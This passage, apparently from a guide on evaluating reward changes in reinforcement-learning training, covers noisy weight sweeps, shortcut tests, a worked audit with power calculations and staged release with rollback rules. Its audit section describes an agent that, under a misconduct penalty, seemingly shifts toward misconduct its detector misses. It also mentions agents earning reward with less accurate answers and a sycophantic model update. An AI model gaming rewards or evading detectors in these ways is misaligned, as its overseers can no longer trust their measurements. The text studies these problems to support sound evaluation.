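A peak in the plot may also be noise. *Auxiliary Clues Aware's Geometry Problem Solving* (2026) tested six weights for an extra reward. As the weight rose from 0 to 0.5, the model scored 7.15%, 7.36%, 7.50%, 7.15%, 7.28% and 6.93%. The paper attributes the lower scores at high weights to interference with the main reward. But the scores go up and down within a range of less than 0.6 points, so the best weight could easily have scored highest by chance.

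Stoianov and colleagues varied the bonus an agent received for looking up relevant documents. With weights of 0, 0.2 and 0.4, their judge flagged 32.5%, 26.7% and 30.7% of the agent's text answers for unsupported claims or broken rules. They suggest that the larger bonus let the agent reach the maximum reward with less accurate answers. That is plausible, but the 5.8-point drop between no bonus and the smaller one has a standard error of about 3.3 points, treating the two sets of answers as separate samples. The agent also gave fewer text answers with the smaller bonus than with none.

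Giving a quality more weight in the reward can make it worse. *Improving LLM-Generated Process Model Quality Through Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes models that draw diagrams of work processes. The syntax score was 0.926 under the baseline reward but 0.662 when correct syntax made up 60% of the reward. In another comparison, the same weighting made no significant difference to syntax. The developer therefore needs several runs at each weight, and should test the chosen weight again with new runs and new questions.

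### New data and separate groups

A test for shortcuts needs tasks that differ from the training tasks in known ways. The developer could give the agent unfamiliar tools, longer assignments or another language, ideally changing one thing at a time to see which matters. Such tests cover only the changes somebody thought of, and people have to label the new outputs.

Predicting the loss from validation data would take less work than measuring it. *Anticipating the Optimism Gap* (Baweja, 2026) tried this with programs that detect jamming and faking of satellite-navigation signals, using statistics such as how much the scores of normal and disrupted signals overlapped. In simulations, the predictions explained 47% of the variation in how much performance dropped for detectors not used to build the prediction model. In the largest set of field recordings, they explained 11%, and for unfamiliar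 kinds of attack they were worse than always guessing the average drop. Baweja had specified in advance which results would refute the method, and counts the failure on unfamiliar attacks as a refutation.

*ODP-Bench* (2025), a comparison of methods for predicting performance on new data, found that current methods fail when groups in the data have strong spurious correlations, which are the shortcuts a developer most needs to find. These predictions may help decide which version to test first, but they can't replace labelled data from new conditions.

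Average scores can also hide losses. Gupta and Joshi cite a study of three models trained on their own majority answers. The models lost the ability to solve 21.6% of problems and gained it for only 0.7%, yet average accuracy stayed flat or rose. This can happen if a model becomes more reliable on problems it could already solve some of the time.

The developer should choose the groups in advance, audit enough outputs from each, and correct for the number of comparisons, as when testing several signals.

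### An audit of 1,600 outputs

For the agent with the misconduct penalty, auditors check 400 outputs from each version on familiar tasks and another 400 from each on new tasks.

| Tasks | Misconduct before | Misconduct after | Change | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 10% | 9% | −1 point | −5.1 to +3.1 |
| New | 10% | 14% | +4 points | −0.5 to +8.5 |

On familiar tasks, the standard error of the change is

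√(0.10 × 0.90 / 400 + 0.09 × 0.91 / 400) ≈ 2.1 points

Flags fell by six points, but the 95% interval for the change in misconduct excludes a fall that large. If every flagged output was real misconduct, the detector caught 80% of cases before the penalty (8 out of 10) and 22% afterwards (2 out of 9). The agent has probably moved towards misconduct that the detector misses.

This conclusion assumes that the auditors catch nearly all misconduct. If they caught only 80% of it, a real six-point fall would look like 4.8 points, which is just inside the interval. The audit also can't rule out a real fall of three points, the smallest improvement the developer cared about.

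On new tasks, the standard error is about 2.3 points. The interval includes zero, so the audit doesn't prove that the penalty increased misconduct. But it does exclude a three-point fall, and a rise of as much as 8.5 points remains plausible. An audit of this size would find a true rise of four points significant only about 41% of the time. For 80% power, the developer would need

(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.10 × 0.90 + 0.14 × 0.86) / 0.04² ≈ 1,030

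outputs per version. The developer also can't yet conclude that the penalty works worse on new tasks than on familiar ones. The two changes differ by five points, but the 95% interval for that difference runs from about −1 to +11.

The developer should keep the old version in use. The penalty hasn't shown the required gain on familiar tasks, and it may do harm on new ones. If the developer still wants to know whether the harm is real, it should audit about 1,030 fresh outputs per version on new tasks. At ten minutes each, the 2,060 outputs would take about 340 hours. Adding outputs to the first audit until the result becomes significant would raise the risk of a false alarm. The result of the new audit would still apply only to these two trained models.

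It may be better to spend some of that time on the 92 cases of misconduct that the auditors found in the new version. Those cases show what the detector misses, so the developer can use them to improve the detector. After that, they are no longer an independent measure, and the improved penalty will need a new audit.

### Releasing in stages

A version that passes all these tests may still disappoint real users. Stoianov and colleagues built an agent that answers questions about a referral programme. They first compared versions on 500 past conversations, then randomly assigned 19,118 customers to one of five systems for nine days.

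One version was trained with a reward for matching the structure and style of good answers. A language-model judge, which the team had calibrated against human preferences, rated this version above the eventual winner in 74.2% of held-out comparisons, excluding ties. With real customers, it closed 78.6% of conversations without a human operator, compared with 84.4% for the winner. A developer who relied on the held-out comparison would therefore have released the worse version. The two rewards also differed in other ways, so the trial doesn't isolate the effect of style.

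The team then tested the winner against the old bot for eight days, with about 17,500 conversations for each. The winner closed 80.8% of conversations without an operator, compared with 63.3% for the old bot. Because customers may give up, the team also checked how many made contact again within 48 hours, and that share fell from 34.1% to 28.9%. Experts reviewed 722 conversation segments and found critical errors in 0.7%, well below the team's limit of 5%. About five weeks of monitoring followed.

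Each stage also needs a rollback rule that specifies a measure, a threshold, a person with the authority to act and a version to restore. Suppose a later version of the misconduct penalty passes its audits and the developer releases it to 1% of users. Auditors check 500 random outputs a week, and the developer withdraws the version if they find misconduct in 65 or more. If the true rate is still 10%, this rule will trigger by mistake in about 2% of weeks. If the rate has risen to 14%, it will trigger in about three weeks out of four. The restored version should have passed the same audits, because it may have the same fault. When OpenAI withdrew a sycophantic GPT-4o update in April 2025, the version it restored was reportedly sycophantic too.

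A staged release delays any benefit and exposes the first users to any harm. A test of a week or two will also miss problems that develop slowly, such as emotional dependence on a chatbot, and an audit can easily miss rare ones. If auditors check 1,000 conversations and find no serious failure, the true rate could still be as high as 0.3%, which would mean 3,000 serious failures a day in a service with a million daily conversations.
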